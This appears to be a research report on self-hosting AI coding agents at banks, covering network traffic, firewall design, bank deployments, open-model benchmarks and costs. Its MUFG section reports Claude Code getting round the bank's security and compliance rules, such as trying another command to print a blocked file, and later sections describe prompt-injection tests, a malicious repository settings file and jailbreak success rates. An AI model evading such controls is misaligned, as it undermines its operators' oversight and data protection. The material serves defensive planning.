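The "agent loop" is the software that sends prompts to the model and acts on its replies. In every row but the first, the files the agent opens and the output of its commands leave the customer's network.

Tabnine can run entirely on a cluster of the customer's own servers, and enterprise customers can get an air-gapped version. Tabnine says that no code, prompts or telemetry (usage reports) leave the customer's network unless the customer configures the product to send them, and a buyer can test this claim. In April 2026, private installations could use only Tabnine's own model, Tabnine Protected, so a buyer who wants a particular open-weight model should ask whether that has changed.

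GitLab's product can fall into either of the first two rows, depending on its settings. If an administrator chooses one of GitLab's vendor models for a feature, that feature sends its requests to a gateway that GitLab hosts, which GitLab calls a hybrid configuration. A customer's own gateway can also forward requests to Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. In a planning issue, GitLab described its own hosted model as the default for each feature except on air-gapped installations. With that default, an administrator who set up a local model for chat but forgot about code review could send every reviewed change to GitLab.

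GitLab also licenses its online and offline customers differently. It has required an add-on for offline licences since version 18.8 and has billed online customers by usage since version 18.9. Both versions were released in early 2026. Usage billing presumably means that GitLab receives some count of requests even when it does not receive the code.

The open-source version of Qodo's review bot, which a company runs itself, also belongs in the row that matches the model it calls. Mistral Large 4 is only a model, so a bank that downloads it has to supply its own agent, gateway and sandbox.

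**A self-managed application with a hosted model.** On 12 November 2026, Anthropic announced a private beta in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). The customer runs the agent software and sandboxes and stores the credentials and session history. Model requests go to Anthropic, a cloud provider or the customer's own gateway. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, points out that every model call therefore leaves the customer's security perimeter, carrying file contents, command output and fetched pages. Vonk worked from the documentation and has not run the beta.

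This arrangement helps with retention more than with exposure. In the hosted version, Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, so zero data retention (ZDR) does not apply. A customer that runs the service itself also stores the transcripts, and its ordinary ZDR terms cover the model calls. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* limited this exception to "Legacy ZDR", so a bank should confirm that its agreement qualifies. The page lists no exception for HIPAA, so a hospital should not assume that its business associate agreement (BAA) covers the product.

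With **a hosted agent and a customer's sandbox**, the vendor's servers run the agent and send commands to a machine inside the customer's network. According to Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines*, Cursor runs the agent loop, the planning and the model, while the customer's machine edits files and runs terminal commands. Anthropic sells two versions. One serves agents that developers build themselves, and according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* (November 2026), neither zero data retention (ZDR) nor HIPAA coverage applies to it. The other serves Claude Code's cloud sessions and was in public beta in November.

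These products expose less source code than an ordinary cloud agent because the full repository stays in-house and the vendor receives only what the agent reads.

A bank that runs Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own infrastructure can send the model requests to Amazon Bedrock to keep its code away from Anthropic. However, Anthropic still receives the conversation through a separate stream that lets users follow and resume sessions from other devices. Anthropic stores the transcript, which can include code. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could not use self-hosted sessions at all as of August 2026. Sessions that an engineer starts in a terminal run on the engineer's own machine and are not part of this arrangement.

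Vendors stress that such machines only make outgoing connections. Cursor notes that customers need no open inbound ports, and Anthropic says it never connects into the customer's network. This keeps strangers from connecting, but the machines still fetch instructions from a queue on the vendor's servers and run them inside the bank. A security team should treat this as remote access, because an intruder who controlled the queue might be able to run commands on the bank's machines.

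The word "perimeter" causes similar confusion. In September 2026, Cursor's *Governed Cloud Agents for private code and internal services* said customers did not need to own the machines "to keep agents inside your security perimeter". It recommended private network links between Cursor's machines and the customer's repositories. These links keep traffic off the public internet, but the code still reaches machines that Cursor manages.

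### What else leaves the network

Even when the model runs in-house, other parts of the tool may contact outsiders.

| Traffic | What it could reveal | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence checks | The customer's identity and number of users | An offline licence |
| Telemetry | Request counts, models used, costs | A setting, backed by a firewall rule |
| Crash reports | Error messages, which may quote code or data | A setting; staff then check logs before sending them |
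| Web search and page fetching | Search terms that the model wrote from private code | Turning the feature off |
| Package downloads | Names of the bank's internal software packages | An internal store of approved packages |
| Remote connectors | Anything the agent sends to the connected service | A short list of approved services |
| Fallback to a hosted model | Whole prompts | Removing hosted models and their keys from the gateway |
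| Software updates | The installed version | Staff import updates after checking them |

A self-hosted installation of Sema4.ai's agent platform contacts the company's servers for licensing, installation files and updates, according to Sema4.ai's *Network endpoints*. Manifest, the maker of a self-hosted gateway for AI models, collects a daily report of 15 fields from each installation. The report excludes prompts, messages and keys, and administrators can turn it off. Neither practice is unusual, and neither exposes source code if the vendors' descriptions are accurate.

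Crash reports carry more risk because an error message can include whatever data the program was processing. Companies can turn these reports off in Anthropic's desktop app, but Anthropic then cannot see failures, and the company's staff have to collect logs and send them by hand. This is probably an improvement for a bank, since someone can read each log before sending it.

A self-hosted tool can still collect usage data without an internet connection. Vendors package self-hosted products with software from Replicated, which has an air-gap mode that stops outgoing connections and stores usage data on the customer's system instead. The vendor or customer has to select this mode, because automatically detecting air-gapped networks proved unreliable. The stored data could leave the network later if the customer sends the vendor a diagnostic file.

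Package downloads can bring in malicious code. Bartlett (2026), in *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers*, reported in November that attackers had hijacked two releases of Microsoft's framework for building agents, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. Each time Python started, the infected packages searched for access tokens to Azure, Git, Hugging Face and automated build systems. A company that ran its own model could still have installed them. An internal package store that held back new releases for a few days would have reduced that risk, and a firewall that blocked unknown destinations might have stopped the stolen tokens from leaving the network.

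Vonk found that when a safety filter blocks a request to the Claude API, a self-hosted Managed Agents server is set by default to have another Claude model answer, possibly a less capable one. The user gets no alert, but the session record shows the switch. The prompt goes to the same company either way, so this is mainly a problem for a bank that has validated one particular model. A gateway that switches to a hosted model without notice when the local one is busy is much worse for confidentiality, because it sends out code that the bank believed would stay inside its network. Administrators can turn off switching between Claude models with one setting, but they can't turn off the session, agent and environment identifiers sent with each call to the Claude API. According to Vonk, these contain no names or content.

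A tool that runs in a terminal is not necessarily self-hosted. CodeRabbit publishes a list of the outside hosts that its command-line review tool must reach, including the customer's Git provider when a review needs it.

### How to test for outgoing traffic

A vendor's list of hosts is a useful start, but a bank should also monitor the tool's network traffic, as Grok Build's uploads show. The payments team's security staff could run the following test before approving a tool.

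1. Install the tool on an isolated test network that blocks all outgoing traffic and records every attempt, including lookups of domain names. Give it an invented repository containing a unique marker and a fake password.
2. Use every feature for at least several days, because some reports go out only once a day. Install an update, sign in and out, and make the program crash.
3. Allow the hosts the vendor lists one at a time, noting what stops working without each.
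4. Decrypt the permitted traffic at the company's proxy and search it for the marker and the password. Compare the volume sent with the size of the prompts as well, because a search would find nothing in a snapshot encrypted like ZCode's.
5. Turn off the local model server. If the tool still answers questions, it is using another model.
6. Repeat the test after each update and keep monitoring afterwards, since some vendors can change a tool's behaviour from their own servers.

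Fedele, an engineer, set out to make Claude Code's installer work without administrator rights and ended up tracing every network call the program makes. He notes that the standard installer needs unrestricted access to Google's storage service and several Anthropic addresses, which many companies do not allow.

### Blocking traffic by default

A company's firewall should refuse every outgoing connection from the agent's sandbox except those on a short list. cc-deck's *Network Filtering* warns that a compromised library, a mistaken download command from the model or a malicious connector could otherwise send source code to a stranger. Anthropic tells customers of its self-hosted environments to set up such a list at their own network boundary, because its product cannot enforce one. The agent in those environments may run shell commands without a person approving them first.

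A list of approved domains still leaves gaps. If the list includes GitHub's public site, malicious code could copy the bank's files into an attacker's GitHub repository. With an internal Git server and package store, the bank could leave GitHub and the public package registry off the list. On rented cloud machines, the sandbox should also have no access to the cloud provider's metadata address, where a program can often obtain the machine's credentials. Anthropic warns that ordinary network rules do not intercept this traffic, so the bank has to block it inside the container.

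Some software has these controls built in. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox blocks direct calls to cloud model providers and confines the agent to declared folders. NVIDIA pairs the sandbox with a model running on local hardware, but the folder restriction also helps with hosted models because it limits what the agent can put in a prompt.

### Access rights, secrets and logs

Running a tool in-house does not stop colleagues from seeing code they should not see. If an index covers all of the bank's repositories, a contractor could ask how fraud scoring works and receive code from a repository the contractor is not allowed to open. The search service should check each user's current repository permissions whenever it returns a result, because a saved copy goes out of date when someone changes teams. This check cannot protect restricted code that the bank has used to fine-tune a model.

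The same problem can arise with shared sandboxes. Any member of a company's Anthropic organisation can start a session in any of its self-hosted environments. If an administrator connects an environment to Slack channels, anyone in the workspace can start sessions in it by default, even without a Claude account. Anthropic therefore advises customers to put on these machines only data that everyone who can start a session there is allowed to read. It also recommends running each session in a fresh container, with access tokens that last only for that session and work only for the repositories it needs.

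Every request has to be scanned for secrets, because passwords tend to appear mid-session in the output of a command. A scanner in the gateway can replace each secret with a placeholder before the model or the logs receive it. Scanners reliably recognise cloud keys with a fixed format but often miss an ordinary word used as a password. It is safer if the agent never receives the secret. In Anthropic's hosted cloud environments, a proxy can add an API key to a request after the request leaves the agent's machine. A bank could build a similar proxy for its own sandboxes.

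Self-hosting also makes the bank responsible for deleting its logs. Anthropic's self-hosted Managed Agents server never deletes sessions based on age, so records accumulate until someone schedules their deletion. The bank could keep two sets of records. The first would list who used the agent, when, with which model and which files it opened. It would contain little code, so the bank could keep it for years to answer auditors' questions. The second would hold the full text of sessions, which engineers need to investigate a bad change or a suspected break-in, and the bank might delete it after a month or two.

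## How have banks, insurers and health organisations deployed these tools?

Banks rarely disclose which files their coding agents read. Most of their public statements are joint announcements with vendors, which tend to name the model and the purpose but not the repositories or the results. Since 2025, however, several large banks have disclosed enough to compare how they limit these tools.

### Models in the bank's own data centres

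The French bank BNP Paribas (2025) gives the clearest account of self-hosting. It announced an internal platform that runs open-source models and Mistral's models on graphics processors in the group's own data centres. The bank's IT staff operate the platform, and each business connects its own software through a standard interface. Early users included the online bank Hello bank! and the group's general inspection department.

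BNP Paribas added that AI already helped its developers write code, but it mentioned this separately from the platform, so the coding tool may or may not use the in-house models. The bank did not say how many developers used AI or give any measure of its effect on their work.

BNP Paribas renewed its contract with Mistral for three years in May 2026. According to BNP Paribas (2026), the work includes on-premises systems for sensitive processes such as "know your customer" checks, in which a bank verifies who its clients are. The bank has its own platform but has not committed to running everything in-house. It chooses among several suppliers' models according to performance, data sensitivity and geography, and it plans to look at Mistral's own computing service.

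HSBC announced a similar deal in December 2025, under which it runs Mistral's commercial models on its internal systems. The listed uses include translation, analysis of lending documents and faster prototyping. ITPro's *HSBC partners with Mistral to fuel bank-wide generative AI adoption* reports that more than 20,000 HSBC developers use coding assistance and that it makes coding 15% more efficient. The 15% figure is for assistance the bank already had when it signed the deal, not for the self-hosted models.

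La Banque Postale, the bank owned by the French post office, chose Mistral Code, a coding assistant, for its IT development teams in May 2026. IPC (2026) gives a first target of 5,000 employees by the end of the year, but that figure covers all the bank's new AI tools, including a general chat assistant, so the number of developers is probably much smaller.

### Sorting repositories by sensitivity

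Developers at Abanca, a bank in Spain and Portugal, prototype in the cloud but keep core banking code on the bank's premises, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Code* (2025). Only the vendor reports this, and it gives no user numbers or results. Mistral described the deployment as "at scale" in the same announcement that opened the product's private beta, so Abanca was probably a very early customer.

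According to the same page, every line of code stays inside the customer's "enterprise boundary", which can be true of Abanca's prototypes only if that boundary includes the cloud.

The hypothetical payments bank could sort its code in a similar way:

| Code | Model the agent may use |
|---|---|
| Careers page and other public websites | Any approved hosted model |
| Internal tools with no customer data | A hosted model under zero data retention (ZDR) |
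| Payments | A model in the bank's private cloud |
| Fraud scoring, and modules whose licence bars sharing | A model on the bank's own machines |

The labels have no effect unless something enforces them. An agent that runs commands on an engineer's laptop can usually open any folder the engineer can, so if the laptop holds both the careers page and the payments code, the agent could accidentally send payments code to the hosted model. A safer design starts each session in a sandbox that contains only one repository. The gateway then looks up that repository's label and sends the prompt to the permitted model. If that model is busy, the request should wait rather than go to a hosted one.

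Code also moves between categories. A prototype built in the cloud may need the core system's interfaces and data formats, and an engineer who copies them across reveals part of that system. A successful prototype may also become core code after a vendor has processed all of it. The bank should check labels when a project changes purpose.

### Hosted models under the bank's own controls

MUFG, Japan's largest financial group, uses hosted models widely. OpenAI (2026), the vendor, says that about 35,000 MUFG Bank employees have ChatGPT Enterprise. MUFG has been more cautious about coding agents.

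According to *MUFG builds compliance-ready Claude Code*, MUFG designed its own version of Claude Code's harness, the software that builds prompts and carries out the model's commands. Stu Taylor, who leads AI for MUFG's global markets business outside Japan, called the original phenomenal, but it was too good at finding information and getting round the bank's security and compliance rules. An agent with a shell can do this without malice. If a rule blocks one command for opening a file, the agent may try another that prints the same file. WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code* names Cursor and GitHub Copilot as tools of the same type.

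A bank that writes its own harness can decide what the agent may open and run, and can more easily record both, but the prompt still goes to whoever hosts the model.

In December 2026, *MUFG deepens AWS AI push across banking operations* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that MUFG Bank had created an environment for using Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock for development work. This need not contradict Taylor, who works in one part of the group. The new environment may also include the controls he found missing, or the bank may have changed its mind. Code sent through Bedrock still goes to Amazon.

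MUFG's core banking system is too large for any AI agent to take in at once. It dates from 1987, and the part built in-house has about 150 million lines, according to DeveloperZine's *1億5,000万ステップの勘定系をどう変えるか？*. At ten tokens per line, that is 1.5 billion tokens, so a model that accepts a million tokens at once could process less than 0.1% of it at a time. When MUFG's IT company had AI agents write code for the system in PL/I, an old mainframe language, the trial ran into token limits. MUFG's credit card company is testing an Amazon service for modernising mainframe software as it moves a core system to the cloud. Such a service generally has to read the old code, so the group appears willing to let a cloud provider process core code, at least in a trial.

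BNY and Deutsche Bank have set different limits, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). BNY lets employees in general build with AI, but on Eliza, a platform the bank governs that runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds each one responsible for the code they commit. That rule gives developers a reason to check what the AI wrote, but it does much less to protect confidentiality, because the agent has already sent the files it read by the time a developer commits a change.

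### Goldman Sachs restricts its coding agents

Goldman Sachs began with a controlled assistant, then allowed much broader use of agents before pulling back. In June 2025 it launched the GS AI Assistant, which lets staff use large language models "firewalled within Goldman" for coding and other tasks (Fortune, 2025). More than 10,000 employees had tried it by then. The assistant uses several companies' models, so the firewall probably controls access and data handling, and at least some of the models probably run elsewhere. The bank's developers also used a version of Claude with Cognition's coding agent Devin. According to AI News, people write the specification, the agent writes and tests the code, and people review the result.

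By 2026 traders and bankers were also using coding agents to monitor clients' trading flows, model positions and market moves, and produce text and charts. In July the chief information officer, Marco Argenti, praised this "vibe coding", in which people without engineering training describe a program and AI writes it. Traders passed their first versions to the engineers to improve.

In October Goldman Sachs updated its internal guidance on Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools. Only engineers, who number about 12,000 of its 47,000 staff, and "strats", the quantitative specialists who work between trading and software, kept their access. All staff could still use the GS AI Assistant. Bloomberg News first reported the change on 2 November, and State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) gives the details.

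Goldman cited productivity and risk management, not a code leak, as its reasons for the change. The change is weak evidence of how much the bank trusts Anthropic. Its engineers still run Claude-based agents for trade accounting, and it was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's share offering.

The restriction does not reduce the amount of source code Goldman sends to vendors, because the engineers, who have most of the code, kept their tools. It probably does more to protect client data and trading systems. An agent usually has the same access as its user, so on a trader's computer it could send client positions to a vendor or run an untested program on live figures. An engineer's program normally goes through review and testing before anyone relies on it. Goldman has not said that it had these risks in mind.

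Cornelißen (2026, *Goldman Sachs*) finds the bank's explanation thin and thinks the real problem has more to do with rules and training. The affected teams had no internal replacement and had gone back to working more slowly. Cornelißen has a point, since Goldman could have kept the traders' agents and limited them to invented data, much as BNY limits its staff to one platform. But if thousands of people without engineering training write programs, engineers have to spend time reviewing the code.

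Goldman had already removed Claude from the internal platform for its Hong Kong bankers in April 2026, for a different reason. It had taken a strict view of its contract and consulted Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. Anthropic said it had never officially supported Claude there. JPMorgan removed Claude from its approved list in Hong Kong in June. A bank with offices in many countries should check where its contract allows staff to use a model before building a process around it.

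| Bank | Main control | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas, HSBC | Some models run on the bank's own machines | The banks |
| Abanca | Core code stays out of the cloud | The vendor only |
| MUFG | Its own agent software; access to Claude Code through Bedrock | Press |
| Goldman Sachs | Only engineers and strats may use coding agents | Press, from internal guidance |
| BNY | Staff build on one governed platform | Press |
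| Deutsche Bank | Developers answer for the code they commit | Press |

None of these banks is known to self-host every AI tool that reads its code. The European banks working with Mistral come closest, but BNP Paribas uses several suppliers and Abanca prototypes in the cloud. Only Goldman and MUFG visibly changed course. MUFG did so because Claude Code bypassed its rules, a problem that moving the model in-house would not have fixed, whereas Goldman cited only productivity and risk management. Banks that had lost code, or feared they had, might not disclose it.

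### What the banks measured

In May 2025, Goldman's president, John Waldron, cited productivity gains of 20% among developer teams using AI, according to Quartz's *Goldman Sachs just hired its first AI coder*. This figure may not be comparable with HSBC's 15%, because the two banks may have measured different things, and an executive's round number is weak evidence without a comparison group. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful*, Argenti has since said that tracking individual employees' use of AI isn't useful, and he instead watches how quickly engineers take an idea into production. That is a better measure of what the bank wants, though many other things affect it, such as how long approvals take.

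The most careful study inside a bank was a six-week experiment with about 100 participants at ANZ in Australia (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), which *Echoes of AI* (2025) summarises. After two weeks of training with GitHub Copilot, participants solved algorithmic problems in Python. The researchers compared people with and without the tool, and also compared the same people in both conditions. Those with Copilot worked faster and wrote better code, but the effect on security was inconclusive.

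The experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped with short, self-contained exercises. It cannot show how much more useful a tool becomes when it can read a bank's private repositories, because the exercises did not need them. A bank deciding whether to expose its payments code would learn more from a trial on its own repairs, comparing a group using a hosted agent with one using a self-hosted agent and one using neither. The bank should record how long each repair took, how many changes it later had to reverse, and how many distinct lines of code each agent sent out.

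### Insurers and hospitals

The German insurer Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic in January 2026 that included Claude Code for its employees. As announced, this access was broader than under Goldman's later rules, which keep coding agents from most staff. The announcement came at the start of the project, so it doesn't show who went on to use the tool or on which systems. Those details matter because an insurer's pricing code is worth more to a competitor than the code for its office tools.

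Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston gave staff a private version of GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud and barred them from using it in direct patient care. The tool is a general assistant rather than a coding agent. With a chat tool like this, a person decides what to paste, so HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard is easier to meet than with a coding agent.

A hospital cannot tell from either case what to expect from a coding agent. It would need to know how often agents came across real patient records in test files and logs, whether a scanner caught those records before the prompt was sent, and whether the business associate agreement covered the version of the tool that developers used. It could measure the exposure by running an agent for a month on repositories seeded with invented patient records, then counting how many appeared in the prompts.

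## What does self-hosting cost, and which risks remain?

A company that moves its coding agent in-house usually has to accept a weaker model, because the strongest ones run only on the servers of their developers and a few cloud partners. It also bears the full cost of hardware and staff, which a hosted vendor would spread over many customers.

### How far behind are the models a company can download?

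The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests open-weight models much as a bank would run them, by downloading the weights and serving them from machines it controls. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the strongest open model when Z.ai, the maker of ZCode, released it in June. GLM-5.2 came fairly close to the leading hosted models on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports from open-source projects. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language, it scored 41.7%, little more than half of what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored.

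Other testers found similar gaps. In the June results from Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the best open model scored less than half as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on the main set of tasks. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports July results for a test that counts a fix only if it works and meets code quality standards.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, has done better. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working in a terminal, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot has an interest in that result, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a slightly higher score of 67%.

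| Test (2026) | Best open model tested | Best hosted model tested |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Main, June | Kimi K2.6, 16% | Claude Opus 4.8, 34.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, July | GLM-5.2, 75.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, 87.1% |
| PortBench, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43.8% | GPT-5.5, 78.0% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, July | MiniMax M3, 21.1% | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 34.7% each |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4% |
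| Artificial Analysis index, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 points | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points |

The hosted column leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored higher in CAISI's tests but which few customers could use.

Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. CAISI calls PortBench "uncontaminated", meaning that its tasks cannot have been in the models' training data. The same pattern appeared when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its general index on 27 October so that 60% of it rests on private tests or hidden answers, and the gap between open and hosted models grew from 3 points to 12. A bank's repositories resemble a private test because they were not in the model's training data.

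Part of that wider gap is unrelated to banking software, however. The new index gives 15% of its weight to a test of scientific work in a terminal. Kimi scored 25 points below Opus 5.5 on an early version of that test, according to Moonshot's own figures. If Artificial Analysis measured a similar difference, the test would account for nearly four of the 12 points.

A bank that self-hosts gets roughly the model capability that hosted customers had half a year earlier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and in April it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. But hosted models have kept improving. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

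### What the gap means for long agent tasks

Small differences in reliability add up when an agent works through many steps. Suppose a task takes *n* model calls, each call goes right with probability *p*, and one bad call ruins the task. The chance of success is then

*S* = *p*ⁿ.

If a task takes 24 calls, as in the payments example, the Senior SWE-Bench success rates of 34.7% and 21.1% correspond to about 95.7% and 93.7% per call. At those per-call rates, the two models would finish a task of 58 calls, the average for a GitHub Copilot session, about 7.7% and 2.3% of the time. The better model would be more than three times as likely to finish as the other, compared with 1.6 times at 24 calls.

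This overstates the problem, because agents often notice a failed test and correct themselves. Moonshot's comparison also includes SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 and Opus 5.5 scored 46.3. Franzen cautions that Moonshot's comparisons combine tests run with different agent software and under different conditions. A bank would have to try both kinds of model on long repairs in its own code to know which result applies.

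Engineers will have to review the agent's work with a hosted model as well as a self-hosted one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Engineers will have to reject more of the work if the model is weaker.

### A break-even calculation

The comparison below uses published prices for hosted tools, but all its figures for servers, power and staff are assumptions that a bank should replace with its own quotes.

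Each engineer runs three agent sessions a day on 220 working days, or 660 a year. A session sends seven million tokens, the average for GitHub Copilot, and the model writes 70,000. The provider has already processed 95% of the tokens sent, because they repeat the earlier conversation, and it charges a lower "cached" price for them. With prices in dollars per million tokens, a hosted session costs

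*c* = 0.35 × *input price* + 6.65 × *cached price* + 0.07 × *output price*.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output. With the 98% discount on cached input that Artificial Analysis lists, a session costs $6.66. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A session with either model costs $2.73 at a 90% cache discount, which is Kimi's discount and an assumption for Sol. Neither session cost includes any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

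The basic unit for self-hosting is a pair of eight-processor servers, which could run Mistral Large 4 for 40 conversations at once. Each server costs $350,000 and lasts four years. It draws 10 kilowatts, including cooling, at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, and its space and support cost $27,000 a year. A pair therefore costs about $250,000 a year. If each session lasts an hour and the servers are never idle, a pair can handle 350,400 sessions a year (40 × 8,760). Running the system takes one and a half staff for the small team and four for the large team, at $200,000 each.

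| | 50 engineers | 1,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a year | 33,000 | 660,000 |
| Servers | 2 | 24 |
| Hardware, power, space and support | $250,000 | $3.0 million |
| Staff | $300,000 | $0.8 million |
| **Self-hosted total** | **$550,000** | **$3.8 million** |
| Hosted total, GPT-6.1 Sol | $90,000 | $1.8 million |
| Hosted total, Claude Fable 5.2 | $220,000 | $4.4 million |
| Share of server capacity used | 9% | 16% |
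| Share at which self-hosting matches Fable 5.2 | 24% | 14% |
| Share at which self-hosting matches Sol | 57% | 33% |

The last two rows come from dividing the self-hosted total by what the servers' full yearly capacity would cost at the hosted price:

*u* = *self-hosted total* ÷ (*sessions at full capacity* × *c*).

Engineers who work eight hours a day for 220 days work about 20% of the hours in a year, so servers that only they use cannot be busy for much more than that. The small team's servers would need to be busy 24% of the time to match the cost of even the expensive hosted model. The team's staff costs alone exceed its Fable bill, so self-hosting would cost more than Fable even with cheaper hardware.

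Self-hosting saves the large team about $600,000 a year compared with Fable 5.2 but costs more than twice as much as Sol. To match Sol's cost, the team would have to double the load on the same servers, most plausibly by running agents overnight on tests, upgrades and reviews. Renting processors in a private cloud and switching them off after hours could also reduce the cost if the hourly price were low enough.

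The large team saves about $600 per engineer, but the quality gap can easily cancel that. If each extra failure takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, 12 extra failures a year would use up the saving. Those 12 failures are less than 2% of the engineer's sessions. The gap on Senior SWE-Bench was nearly 14 percentage points, though everyday tasks are easier than that test.

Running the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would raise the bill further. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At eight bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 20 H200 processors, so a company would need at least three servers even before adding memory for users' conversations. On these assumptions, few companies would self-host to save money, and those that do self-host are mostly paying for control over their code.

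### Which routes of exposure self-hosting closes

Running the agent, the gateway and the model on its own machines prevents a bank's code from leaking through the vendor, but the code can still leak through most of the routes that involve an engineer's laptop or the repository itself.

| Route | After full self-hosting |
|---|---|
| Vendor stores prompts | Closed |
| Thief breaks into the vendor's systems | Closed for prompts and for repository keys the vendor would have held |
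| Court order served on the vendor | Closed; a court can still order the bank to hand over its own logs |
| Vendor trains on the code | Closed |
| Prompt injection | Open, though a strict firewall limits where a hijacked agent can send code |
| Insiders | Open, and the bank's own session logs give them another place to look |
| Over-broad access to repositories | Open |
| Stolen developer credentials | Open |
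| Poisoned editor extensions | Open |

Open models may be somewhat more vulnerable to planted instructions than hosted ones. CAISI ran models as agents in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models did, but not as long as the US hosted models.

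Some of these weaknesses are in the agent's software, so moving the model in-house does not fix them. In May 2026 the security firm Adversa AI showed that a repository can contain a settings file that makes an agent start an outside program as soon as the engineer accepts a "trust this folder" prompt. VentureBeat reports that the command-line agents from Anthropic, Google, Cursor and GitHub all offered "trust" as the default answer. Several such agents can use a model on a local server, but the prompt would be the same.

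A thief with an engineer's GitHub token can copy the repositories that the engineer can open, even if the bank hosts its own AI model. The poisoned Nx Console extension searched specifically for Claude Code's settings file, as well as for access tokens, and its makers removed it after 11 minutes.

Self-hosting could even lead engineers to send code to outside AI tools again. An engineer whose in-house agent fails on a hard bug has a reason to paste the code into a personal account with a stronger model. According to VentureBeat's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, 45% of employees now use AI regularly, and 67% reach it through accounts that their employer does not control, though those figures cover all kinds of work, not just programming. A bank that self-hosts should watch for this, and may be better off offering an approved hosted tool for its less sensitive code.

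### Risks that come with running the servers

A hosted vendor locks, patches and monitors its own servers. Forlini quotes Rob Gregory, Optiv's security chief, describing the exchange as "trading control for responsibility".

**Open model servers.** The instructions for Kimi K3.1 Pro give a single command for starting the model on vLLM. The command sets no password, and the sample request that follows doesn't include one. This is harmless on an isolated test machine, but on a machine reachable from the internet, any stranger could use the bank's processors. A stranger who reached an unprotected gateway or its logs could also read engineers' prompts. The bank should put the model server on a private network segment and let only the gateway connect to it.

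Moonshot distributes Kimi's weights in a format that holds only numbers, so the weight files cannot carry program code. But one set of loading instructions on the same page includes the option "trust_remote_code=True", which tells the loading software to run code from the model's download folder. A rule that allows only safe weight formats would not prevent this. The bank's staff need to read that code and keep a fixed copy, so that a later change by the developer does not run unnoticed.

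**Flaws in the software around the model remain a risk.** On 7 May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. One let a crafted prompt run an attacker's code on the machine that hosted the agent. The other let the model call a file-transfer function that the developers had exposed by accident, so an attacker could escape the sandbox. A vendor that builds its agent on such a framework installs the fix for its customers. A company that has built its own agent has to learn of the flaw and install the fix itself, ideally before attackers try to exploit it.

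**Compromised packages.** TeamPCP, the group behind the GitHub theft, attacked the gateway program LiteLLM in spring 2026. Malware in a gateway is especially dangerous because every prompt passes through the gateway, which often holds the keys to several models. The group also attacked the security scanner Trivy, the command-line tool of the password manager Bitwarden and, on 12 May, packages from Mistral AI. The security firm Trend Micro counted at least seven waves of attacks by the group between March and mid-May.

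Signatures did not reliably protect users. On 19 May attackers published 639 malicious versions of JavaScript packages that carried valid certificates of origin, obtained with a maintainer's stolen identity. The same day the group uploaded three infected versions of a Microsoft Python package within 35 minutes, and the package index quarantined all three. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would probably have kept these packages out too, but it delays security fixes, so a bank would need a separate, faster process for those.

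**Misuse.** Anthropic and OpenAI look for customers' accounts that thieves are using to plan attacks. Nobody does this for a self-hosted model unless the bank does. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. CAISI also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

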